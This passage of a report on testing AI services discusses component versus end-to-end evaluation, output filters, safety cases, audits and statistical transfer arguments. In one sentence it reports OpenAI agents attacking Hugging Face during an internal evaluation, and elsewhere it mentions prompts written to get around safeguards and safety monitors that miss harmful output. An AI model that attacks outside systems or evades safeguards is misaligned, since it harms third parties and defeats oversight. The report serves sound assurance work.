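| Ana | 6 polyps, largest 12 mm | 6 polyps, largest 2 mm | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Bea | 2 polyps, largest 12 mm | 2 polyps, largest 2 mm | 7 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Cara | 2 polyps, largest 12 mm | 2 polyps, largest 2 mm | 7 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Dina | 2 polyps, largest 4 mm | 2 polyps, largest 4 mm | 7 years | 3 years | 7 years |

The application misreads 12 mm as 2 mm for Ana, Bea and Cara, but a test of the recommendation alone would catch the error only for Bea. Ana's six polyps are enough to bring her back after three years, whatever their size. Cara's recommendation is right but doesn't follow from the facts in her summary. Perhaps the model used the correct size for the recommendation and then copied it wrongly into the summary. For Dina, the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, so engineers should work on the recommendation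 step, not the extraction step.

Errors that do no harm in one group of patients may do harm in another. Suppose the application misreads the polyp size in 10% of reports, and in 80% of those cases another fact leads to the same recommended interval anyway. In 100 reports, about ten sizes would be wrong but only about two recommendations. Now suppose the hospital starts using the application for patients with fewer polyps, where another fact leads to the same interval only 20% of the time. The share of wrong recommendations rises from 2% to 8%, although the application reads the reports as well as before. Checking only the recommendations would not have warned the hospital of this, but checking the facts would have shown that 10% of the sizes were wrong.

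Checks on the steps can contain errors too. In a few cases, SoftServe's program lacked rules for unusual combinations of facts, so it could have marked a correct recommendation as wrong. A planned check of whether the experts' own facts and recommendations were consistent with one another might have revealed such gaps, but SoftServe did not run it during the pilot.

The case study also says that extracting the facts one at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. This result is hard to interpret because the facts extracted one at a time were part of the reference set, which counted as correct by definition.

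### How close the hospital's test came to live use

SoftServe tested the real application on real reports, so the evidence is fairly close to live use on the first of the four points, the thing tested. The configuration differed slightly because the hospital changed the prompt to produce the facts in a fixed, machine-readable format instead of the usual paragraph. This may have had no effect, but the form of the answer did change most models' scores in the triage study described earlier. The hospital could find out by running both prompts on the same reports and comparing the recommendations.

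SoftServe acknowledges that the reports vary too much for a sample of 100 to represent the conditions of use. A sample of that size also makes the accuracy estimate less precise. If the application had got 95 of the 100 recommendations right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

The test measured agreement with an expert. It did not measure whether clinicians notice a wrong summary or follow a correct one, and clinicians at Penda Health often didn't follow sound advice.

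### The Starter Kit's order of tests

IMDA used lessons from the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies to write voluntary guidelines. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts written to get around the application's safeguards. An organisation first decides which of these risks matter and what scores it would accept. There is no universal pass mark because a tool for diagnosing patients has to be more accurate than one for general enquiries.

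The organisation then tests the output of the finished application, with all its parts and safeguards in place. This shows how the application behaves when people use it, so the result is directly relevant to deciding whether to release it. The organisation tests the parts afterwards, which helps to find the cause if the output is poor.

IMDA recommends testing the parts even when the output looks good, because a correct answer can hide a fault. It gives the example of an application that answers correctly although its retriever has found irrelevant documents. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how long she has to dispute a card payment. The retriever returns a page about mortgages, but the model answers 120 days because it learned from its training data that this period is common. This happens to be the bank's rule, so an output test would count the answer as correct. If the bank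 later shortens the period to 90 days and updates its policy document, the assistant may still answer 120.

Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro followed the same order in a separate exercise with IMDA. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how the airline's public search assistant was tested with 2,800 questions. About two thirds of the questions were fully synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.

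Resaro divided each answer into separate claims, such as "a visa is required", and compared them with the claims in a reference answer. A claim that wasn't in the reference lowered the precision score, and a reference claim that the answer left out lowered the recall score. These scores measure whether the answers are right and complete but don't identify why they fall short, because the model might have invented an extra claim or taken it from an irrelevant document.

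To tell these apart, Resaro measured whether the retrieved documents were relevant, whether any necessary ones were missing, and whether the documents supported the claims in the answer, which it calls faithfulness. The bank's answer about disputed payments would be correct but not faithful, since nothing on the mortgage page supports it.

An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, which describes a test of the Singapore Academy of Law's research assistant, warns that newer decisions can supersede older ones. If the assistant retrieves an old judgment and summarises it accurately, a lawyer who relies on the summary may still get the law wrong. Resaro concludes that testers need to consider correctness, faithfulness, citations and completeness together.

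Checking the steps is harder when an agent chooses them itself. Singapore AISI recommends comparing an agent's actions with the exact intended sequence only when its workflow is fixed in advance. An agent with more freedom may get the right result by another route, which a strict comparison would count as an error. For example, the bank's assistant could look up the refund policy before or after the customer's account, but it must confirm who the customer is before paying the refund. A useful test therefore checks only the necessary milestones and the final state.

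The UK's AISI adds that a record of an agent's reasoning can reveal unsafe behaviour even when the task ends without harm. If the assistant tries to send a refund to the wrong account and fails only because the account is closed, the final balance shows nothing unusual.

### Testing a part alone and running the service without it

IMDA describes two ways to test a part of an application. Testers can examine the part in isolation or run an ablation test, which compares the application's performance with and without the part.

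Isolated and ablation tests can give quite different results. Suppose the bank tests what its output filter can recognise in isolation by sending it 100 objectionable messages directly, and the filter blocks 90. The bank then uses an ablation test to measure how much the filter helps this assistant, running the same 10,000 customer requests with and without it. The assistant gives 20 objectionable answers without the filter and 15 with it, a reduction of only a quarter, perhaps because the model's real lapses are subtler than the messages the testers wrote.

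Ablation can also make a useful safeguard look useless. Suppose the prompt instructs the model never to give out account numbers, and a filter blocks any that appear. Removing either the instruction or the filter changes nothing, because the other still keeps account numbers out of the output. A bank that tested only one removal at a time might decide that it could remove both.

Ablation showed that the brevity instruction in Claude Code's prompt was harmful, but testers learn little by removing a part that a service can't do without. A research assistant without a retriever is a different product, so replacing the retriever may be more useful than removing it. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) tested every combination of three retrieval models and two language models on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Testing all six combinations can show whether a retriever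 helps one language model more than the other. The choice of retriever affected the results more than the choice of language model.

That ranking of the parts may not hold for other services. In Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, even a perfect retriever would not have prevented most of the failures. Answering a legal question depends heavily on finding the right passage, while a bank's assistant also has to carry out a series of actions correctly.

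### Missing results and the later Sandbox

The pilot's organisers did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, which have little reason to want their failure rates known. It also means that the AI Verify Foundation can report which tests the participants chose and what difficulties they had, but not how well the applications performed.

Most of the tests were also small, using a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. A few hundred can reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Even the roughly 10,000 prompts that the Starter Kit gives for detecting a failure rate of 0.01% are too few. Unique reports that its small samples made its results less statistically reliable. Testers in three of the 17 pilot cases had trouble repeating results because the same application gave different answers to the same input.

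None of the testers could use live production data during the pilot, so it documents how organisations test their applications but doesn't show that the tests predicted failures in use. To show that, an organisation would have to record the error rate it expects before release and compare that with the actual rate afterwards, as OpenAI did when it replayed ChatGPT conversations. Changi General Hospital could start by counting how often clinicians correct a summary and checking whether they correct the same facts that the application got wrong in testing. The foundation's report suggests observing where users ignore or overrule an application.

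The pilot has since become a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025 according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) counts 30 tested applications. This total seems to include those from the pilot, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases for 2025 and 13 for 2026. The new applications include agents for accounting and recruitment, and a second application from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

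The recap includes no test results for any of these applications. Resaro's account of the legal research assistant, one of the 13 new cases, gives lessons for testers but no scores. In May 2026, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation could make their methods more consistent, but customers would still need to know how often an accredited firm's favourable results were followed by failures in use.

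The Sandbox isn't set up to collect that information. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, an organisation and a testing firm choose each other after commercial discussions and have three months to complete the tests and write a case study. Both benefit if the case study makes a good impression, since one sells or uses the application and the other sells tests. Three months also leaves little time to follow an application into live use and count the failures that the tests missed.

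## What rules and standards ask for

Companies joined Singapore's pilot by choice and could keep their test results private. By contrast, a company that sells medical devices in the United States must by law validate the device it will sell and justify any substitute it tests instead. The official texts on AI in general are newer, and most of them leave that justification implicit.

### Medical devices

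In 1990 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to regulate how companies design medical devices. It had found that almost half of all device recalls over five years involved a design problem. The resulting rule took effect in 1997. As published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it required manufacturers to validate a design on "initial production units, lots, or batches, or their equivalents". They also had to test production units "under actual or simulated use conditions" and show that the devices met users' needs and suited their intended uses.

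This wording covers all four points of comparison: the thing tested, its configuration, the conditions of use and the outcome measured. A production unit matches what customers receive on the first two, and users' needs determine which outcome to measure.

The rule distinguished validation from verification, which checks whether a design meets its specification. Component tests are often enough for verification. For example, if a specification requires a glucose sensor to read within 5% of the true value, a laboratory can test the sensor by itself. In comments published with the rule in 1996, FDA allowed manufacturers to do some validation during verification, but not to substitute verification for validation. Flight 501 illustrates the danger of that substitution, because the specification of the inertial reference unit left out the Ariane 5 trajectory.

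FDA also explained why a prototype is not good enough for final validation. The people who build prototypes usually know more about the work than production staff and work under better-controlled conditions. Manufacturers then often change the device to make it easier to produce, which can affect how it works. Anthropic had a comparable problem in 2025, when a method meant to save time on its servers sometimes picked the wrong tokens.

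The words "or their equivalents" allow a substitute, but FDA required the manufacturer to document how it made the substitute and how this might differ from initial production. If there were differences, the manufacturer had to justify why the results were still valid for the production units.

Suppose a company validates its software for finding fractures in X-rays on a powerful research computer, but hospitals will run a compressed version on a smaller machine. The company would have to describe these differences and give a transfer argument, which explains why the compressed version should find the same fractures. If it can't, it has to test the version that hospitals will use.

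In its comments, FDA demands this justification for a substitute device but not for simulated use, which can be just as misleading. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real people using the same models.

On 2 February 2026, FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced the old US wording with an international standard, ISO 13485. The standard's design requirements are now binding for devices in the two higher risk classes and for any device automated with software. Clause 7.3.7 requires manufacturers to validate the design on representative product, which includes initial production units, batches or their equivalents, and to record why they chose that product. If the device has to work with other devices, they must validate it while it is connected to them.

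Manufacturers therefore have to record why the tested product is representative, even if they used ordinary production units. The clause doesn't mention actual or simulated use, but the validation has to show that the product can meet the requirements of its intended use. FDA's question-and-answer document, *Quality Management System Regulation*, describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar. An older audit guide on FDA's website supports this reading. It lists clause 7.3.7 beside the old US rule and includes testing production units under actual or simulated use as part of validation.

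A good rationale is of little use without records of what the manufacturer tested. In a warning letter, FDA objected to a firm's two validations of its LVT100 device. The person responsible said that both had used initial production units, but the reports gave no serial numbers and the firm had not kept production records. The firm therefore could not show that the results applied to the devices it sold. For an AI service, the corresponding record would include the model version, the prompt, the settings and the type of hardware.

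The 1996 comments also give guidance on when a component test is enough after a change. A chemical analysis may be enough if a manufacturer adds chromium to the steel of a surgical instrument, but a manufacturer that changes how it sterilises a catheter has to validate the new process. The general rule is that a manufacturer must validate any change that later inspection and testing can't verify. By this standard, adding a line to a chatbot's prompt is more like changing the sterilisation process, because reading the line doesn't show how it affects the answers.

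The audit guide treats software similarly, counting tests of software units, subsystems and their integration as verification. Validation checks the software in its actual or simulated environment, including inside the final device where appropriate. The manufacturer has to set the pass criteria in advance. But FDA warned in 1996 that even validation can't give enough assurance for some devices, especially those with a lot of software. This is one reason manufacturers have to control the whole design process as well as test the result.

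### Official texts on AI

Four texts apply to AI more widely. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) are also voluntary.

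| Text | What is tested | Under what conditions | Must a component result be justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules with ISO 13485 | Representative finished devices | Intended use, including any necessary connections to other devices | Yes; the manufacturer records why the tested product is representative |
| NIST framework, Measures 2.3 and 2.5 | The AI system that the organisation will deploy | Similar to those of deployment | Not expressly, but the organisation documents how far its results generalise |
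| EU AI Act | The high-risk system | Suited to its intended purpose; real-world tests are optional | Not expressly |
| EU code of practice | The general-purpose model and the measures that reduce its risks | Tools and surrounding software like those expected in use | Partly; results have to be valid outside the test |
| UK AISI principles | Safeguards against misuse | Threats that the developer specifies in advance | Yes, as part of justifying that all the evidence is sufficient |

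NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of deployment (Measure 2.3). It also asks them to show that the system they will deploy is valid and reliable, and to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed it (Measure 2.5). A bank that tested its assistant only in English would have to note that the results may not hold for customers who write in Spanish. Documenting such limits is a useful part of a transfer argument, but the bank also needs reasons why the results should hold for the customers they are supposed to cover, which NIST doesn't expressly ask for in either measure.

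The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it or has it developed, to test the system before putting it on the market or into service. Before testing, the provider must choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. A high score for the underlying language model would not be enough, because the requirements apply to the whole system. But the testing provisions don't require the provider to explain every difference between the test and live use. The provider may run trials in real-world conditions, with safeguards such as informed consent, but doesn't have to.

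These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

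The EU code focuses on the model because the Act places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers who sign the code still agree to evaluate the model with tools and surrounding software that match its expected use. They also agree to ensure that the evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the tests.

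This would matter for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose benchmark score depended heavily on the harness. A developer that tested it only with a weak harness would underestimate what customers could do with it. But the code requires evidence about serious risks from the model, such as help with weapons. From an evaluation that satisfies the code, the bank can learn little about whether the assistant will pay the right refunds.

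Under the UK principles, the developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence and plans further assessment after release, and it has to justify why all of this is sufficient. Evidence about a single filter can contribute, but it doesn't show that the safeguards together meet the requirement, because two filters might each do well in separate tests and still miss the same requests. A test of the whole set would show how much gets through.

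### What the developer and the deployer can each test

The deployer is the organisation that puts a service into use, such as the bank. The model's developer can't test every service that its customers build. If 2,000 businesses used a model, running 300 test conversations for each would take 600,000 conversations for every new version, and any business could change its prompt the next day. The developer would also need to know each firm's rules to judge the results, since a refund that is correct at one bank may break another's policy.

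Usage records don't solve this problem. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from software developers. An average over all users may therefore be a poor estimate for either group. OpenAI's main replay study excluded services built on its API.

The deployer, by contrast, can run end-to-end tests without seeing inside the model, and it knows which answers its customers need. But it usually can't inspect the model's training or the servers that run it. If the deployer's test questions were in the training data, the score may be too high, and the deployer would have no easy way to find out. It also can't check what the developer's tests left out.

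Medical device rules put most of the responsibility on the company that makes the finished device. They do not apply to component manufacturers, and FDA counts software as a component if it is intended to be part of the finished device. The company that makes the finished device has to assess its suppliers, even if it does all the quality control itself. If it can't audit a supplier, it can use the supplier's past performance, continued monitoring, and inspection and testing. FDA warns that a supplier's certificate may not be enough without further evaluation.

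FDA also doesn't let a manufacturer claim exemption from the rule by calling its device unfinished just because someone still has to sterilise it or insert the software.

The same division would suit many AI services, with the deployer responsible for the assembled service and for assessing the model's supplier. But the supplier of a hosted model can change it without the deployer's knowledge, whereas a delivered batch of steel stays the same after the manufacturer inspects it. So a deployer needs notice of changes as well as information about the model at the time of purchase.

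The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act's minimum list for this documentation covers items such as versions, input formats and training data but doesn't expressly include test results. For a high-risk system, the provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A bank with a low-risk assistant would have to negotiate such terms itself, and a small bank may not have the bargaining power to get them.

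Someone still has to decide who does what. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a table listing the responsibilities of the organisation's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring in use. An assessor then interviews these groups and rates the process and its results against good practice. The table could help the bank notice, for example, that its supplier expects customers to test the output filter while the bank assumes the supplier has done it.

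### What auditors should examine and see

Outside auditors could do some of the checking that a deployer can't do itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in the demand for audits.

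Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They warn against "abstraction errors", such as judging the risk of a whole system or organisation from an evaluation of one component alone. An audit limited to public products would have missed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while running in an internal evaluation.

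Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and call the first the peak of current practice. They recommend it for leading models in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, auditors rely more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they have more access to non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

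Depending on the level, auditors could have access to the model's internals, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Companies have reasons to refuse some of this access, as Unique did in Singapore's pilot. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse or summarise material that a company can't share directly, though the auditors would have to trust that system.

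Vadlamani and colleagues divide access by type of auditor. A company's own teams usually see everything, trusted outside auditors see part of the system, and independent researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. Regulators may have partial or full access. No group sees every risk, because users often run into behaviour that never occurred in the company's controlled tests. In the Claude episodes, customers noticed the decline, but only Anthropic's engineers could find its causes.

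An auditor with more access still has to decide what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness, so an auditor would have had to choose a definition before reaching a verdict.

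Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because the model, the software around it or users' behaviour has changed. They propose that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If the bank changed its assistant's reasoning setting, for example, a finding that assumed the old setting would lapse until someone repeated the relevant tests or explained why the change didn't matter.

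Evidence that such audits work is still limited. Kim and colleagues interviewed six experts and tried their method on two real systems: a tool that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The method identified problems specific to each system, but the researchers applied it themselves. They did not study whether a better process causes better results. An organisation that does well in such an assessment therefore still needs test results from its own service.

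## How to argue that a component result holds in production

Suppose the bank has tested its assistant's output filter on 1,000 harmful answers, and the filter missed 50. The bank wants to use this result as evidence that customers will rarely see a harmful answer. It needs a transfer argument, because the test measured how the filter handles prepared answers, but the claim is about what customers see.

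### The steps of the argument

A transfer argument for the filter could have six steps.

1. State the production claim precisely enough that evidence could refute it. For example, from December to February, no more than one request in 1,000 will end with the customer seeing a harmful answer. The bank also has to define which answers count as harmful.
2. State the component result just as precisely, including the version of the filter and the origin of the test answers.
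3. List the differences between the test and live use in the thing tested, its configuration, its conditions of use and the outcome measured.
4. For each difference, explain why it doesn't matter, correct the result for it, or remove it with a new test.
5. Compare the resulting prediction with a test of the assembled service.
6. List the changes that would void the result.

In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim observe that researchers writing about generalising from experiments mostly describe "threats", explanations of what might go wrong, and rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They suggest that citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. This makes it tempting to stop after the third step.

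In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts to review the justifications. Without these justifications, they consider it wrong to infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. By that standard, the filter's 5% miss rate so far applies only to the 1,000 prepared answers in the test.

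The table gives one difference that the bank might find on each point.

| Point | Difference between the test and live use | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | Testers sent answers straight to the filter; in live use, other software reformats them first | Send some of the same answers through the live path and compare the verdicts |
| Configuration | If the live filter takes more than two seconds, the service sends the answer unchecked | Block the answer instead, or measure how often this happens at busy times |
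| Conditions of use | Bank staff wrote the harmful answers; in live use, the model writes them | Test the filter on harmful answers that the model has written |
| Outcome measured | Testers counted the filter's verdicts; the claim is about what customers see | Confirm that the app displays nothing until the filter has finished |

A short comparison will probably settle the first difference. The differences in configuration and outcome could let harmful answers through no matter how accurate the filter is, but the bank can remove both differences by changing the service. The difference in conditions of use affects the miss rate itself.

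### The filter's miss rate on the model's own answers

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 2% of live requests. Multiplying this by the filter's 5% miss rate suggests that customers see a harmful answer in 0.1% of requests, which would just meet the claim. But if the filter misses 40% of the model's harmful answers to live requests, the rate is 0.8%, and 800 harmful answers reach customers in every 100,000 requests instead of 100.

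Let E be the event that the model gives a harmful answer to a live request, and M the event that the filter misses it. The probability that a harmful answer reaches the customer is

P(E and M) = P(E) × P(M | E),

where P(M | E) is the probability of a miss given that the model has produced a harmful answer in live use. The formula is always true, even if the model and the filter tend to fail together. The bank went wrong by using a different number for P(M | E). It had measured the miss rate on test answers and assumed that the miss rate on the model's own answers was the same.

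*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for approving AI systems that uses the same formula, with an added factor for the severity of the harm. The method requires separate evidence for each factor. The evidence for the filter's factor must come from tests in which the model has already failed.

A filter can miss 5% of harmful answers in a test and 40% in live use, even if it catches the same share of each kind of answer in both. Suppose it catches every blatant harmful answer and half of the subtle ones. Bank staff wrote 900 blatant answers and 100 subtle ones for the test, so the filter missed 50 of the 1,000, or 5%. In live use, 80% of the model's harmful answers are subtle because it learned in training to avoid most blatant harm, so the filter misses 40% of all harmful answers.

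The same cases are often difficult for several parts of a system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses this problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Engineers hoped that such programs would fail on different inputs, so that one would work where another failed. In experiments, the combined programs were more reliable than a single program, but much less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every program. If the bank's refund policy is ambiguous, the model may misread it, and a filter that relies on the same policy may accept the misreading.

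A second filter might therefore help less than its test score suggests. In Srivastava's example, one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time. Both would fail 2% of the time if their failures were independent, but if nobody knows how the failures are related, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and at 10% the weaker safeguard adds nothing.

The bank can measure the right miss rate by testing the filter on harmful answers from the model itself. In 5,000 realistic requests, the model would give about 100 harmful answers. If the filter missed 40 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 30% to 50%. The service would then give harmful answers to between 0.6% and 1.0% of requests, if the 2% rate for the model alone is accurate. Reviewers have to find the harmful answers without using the filter, because the answers it flags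 include none of its misses.

### Correcting for a different mix of requests

If the bank had known what share of the model's harmful answers were subtle, it could have calculated the 40% from its original test. This calculation, called reweighting, works for many differences between test and production conditions. Suppose the assistant makes errors on 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. If 90% of the requests in the bank's test are easy and 10% are hard, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If 60% of production requests are easy and 40% are hard, the expected error rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%, about three times as high.

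In general, with an asterisk for production and z for the type of request,

P*(error) = sum over z of P(error | z) × P*(z).

The error rate for each type comes from the test, and the share of each type comes from production. The bank can estimate the shares from its records without knowing whether the live answers were right, so the method takes little work.

Pearl and Bareinboim apply the formula to a treatment that researchers have tested in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the researchers can estimate its effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles effects for each age group, weighted by the group's share of New York's population. Likewise, the bank can reweight its test results only if a hard request is as difficult for the assistant in production as in the test,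 and if every type of production request occurs in the test. If the staff never wrote a request in Spanish, reweighting can't produce an error rate for Spanish.

The choice of groups for reweighting also matters. In a second version of the example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the researchers recorded people's language skills but not their age. Age affects how well the treatment works. Language skills vary with age but have no effect of their own on how well it works. If New Yorkers have the same mix of ages as the people studied but acquire the skills earlier in life, the original result needs no correction, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error.

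The bank could make this mistake by sorting requests by length. In its test, staff wrote long messages for complicated problems and short ones for simple problems, so the error rate was 20% for long messages and 1% for short ones. In production, 40% of messages are long, so reweighting by length predicts an error rate of 8.6%. But suppose many customers dictate their messages and ramble, and only a quarter of the long messages concern complicated problems. Complicated problems then make up 10% of requests, as they did in the test, and the true error rate is 2.9%. The test's original estimate was accurate, and reweighting made it about three times too high.

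The bank can't tell which situation it is in from data on message length. It has to find out why the lengths differ, for instance by reading a sample of long messages. Pearl and Bareinboim express such knowledge in a diagram of causes and effects, with a mark on every process that may differ between the two settings. Leaving a process unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. If the process by which the model answers a given type of request is unmarked, reweighting by type is valid. Once the supplier updates the model, that process needs a mark, and the old error rates no longer transfer. If every process has a mark, the experiment provides no information about the new setting.

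These examples need only simple arithmetic. For more complicated diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that determines whether a result can transfer and, if so, returns the formula. The procedure can't check whether the diagram is right.

Reweighting needs another adjustment when the service itself influences the mix of requests. Suppose a new version of the assistant gives shorter answers, and more customers write back in confusion. These follow-up messages are hard to answer, so the share of hard requests rises. The bank's records of the old version would understate that share, so the bank needs to estimate the mix under the new version, perhaps from a small trial.

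The corrected figure is also less certain than the original. If the test had 1,000 requests, only 100 were hard, and 20 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 13% and 29%. Even if the 1% for easy requests is exact, the production error rate, estimated at 8.6%, could be between about 6% and 12%. A bank that expects to reweight its results should therefore include more hard requests in the test.

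### Interactions and the check on the assembled service

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a structure for arguing that AI systems won't cause a catastrophe, which also suits the bank's smaller problem. The developer defines the system and its setting, specifies the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into subsystems and argues that each is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own. Finally, it looks for ways interactions between subsystems could cause one. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent and the classifier that monitors it form a single subsystem. The bank's model and filter likewise belong in one subsystem, because the harm depends on both.

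The bank's calculation so far assumes that the assistant does not try again after a blocked answer. Suppose it instead writes one new answer whenever the filter blocks the first. If half of these second answers are harmful and the filter again misses 40%, they add 2% × 60% × 50% × 40% = 0.24% to the rate, which rises from 0.8% to just over 1%. A test of the filter on single answers would not include these second attempts, however realistic the answers were.

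Simple rules for combining component scores can also mislead. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes software that attaches a machine-readable safety claim to each component and combines the claims as developers assemble the system. For two models that vote on an answer, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, he suggests using the lower score as a conservative choice. The same rule would overstate performance for parts that work in sequence. If the retriever finds the right document for 80% of requests, the model handles that document correctly 60% of the time, and the answer needs both, only 48% of requests get a sound answer.

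Some safety specialists think dividing up the argument is a mistake. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise proposals for separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. They also object that current safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on finding no problem at deployment. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development as well as tests. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, make separate arguments about the model and the system around it, but include both in a single case. This seems better for the bank, which needs the separate numbers to see why the rate is high and the combined argument to notice the second answers.

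Even a carefully justified assumption may be wrong, and the bank can include that doubt in its calculation. Suppose the bank improves its filter until the filter misses only 5% of the model's own harmful answers, which brings the calculated rate to 0.1%. The bank is 95% confident that this miss rate will hold in production. If it doesn't, the filter will at worst catch nothing. The expected rate is therefore up to 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 2% = 0.195%, almost double the calculated rate. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar calculation, which conservatively counts the system as failing whenever a design assumption doesn't hold.

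The check on the assembled service can reduce this doubt with fairly few tests. Suppose one employee predicts a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% and another predicts 0.8%. In 1,000 realistic end-to-end tests, the first expects about one harmful answer to get through and the second expects about eight. The bank could accept the higher prediction if it finds four or more. If the true rate is 0.1%, it has a 2% chance of finding that many and wrongly accepting the higher prediction. If the true rate is 0.8%, it has a 4% chance of finding three or fewer.

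A good result here would not prove the 0.1% claim, because one harmful answer in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 0.5%. Showing that a transfer argument is wrong takes much less testing than establishing the rate without one.

There is little direct evidence that writing such arguments makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues report that critics have pointed this out, and that organisations use safety cases because the approach seems sensible. They also cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, after which a review warned that the approach could degenerate into paperwork. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case" on how the system could fail. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. A bank can still ask a member of staff to look for differences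 between the test and production that its argument left out.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

To support the 0.1% claim without any component evidence, the bank would need many more end-to-end tests. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can rule out a rate of p or higher with confidence c once this probability is no more than 1 − c. The number of tests it needs, all without a failure, is therefore

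n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this gives 2,995 tests. The table shows the number for other targets.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |
| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 9.2 million |

The formula also shows why the 10,000 prompts in Singapore's Starter Kit are too few to reliably detect a failure rate of 0.01%. At that rate, 10,000 independent tests have a 37% chance of showing no failures. A tester would need about 92,100 tests to be 99.99% confident of seeing at least one.

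These are minimum numbers, because they assume no test fails. With one failure, the bank would need about 4,700 tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, and with two it would need about 6,300. The bank can't fix the fault and leave the failure out of the count, because the repaired service is a new version and needs its own tests.

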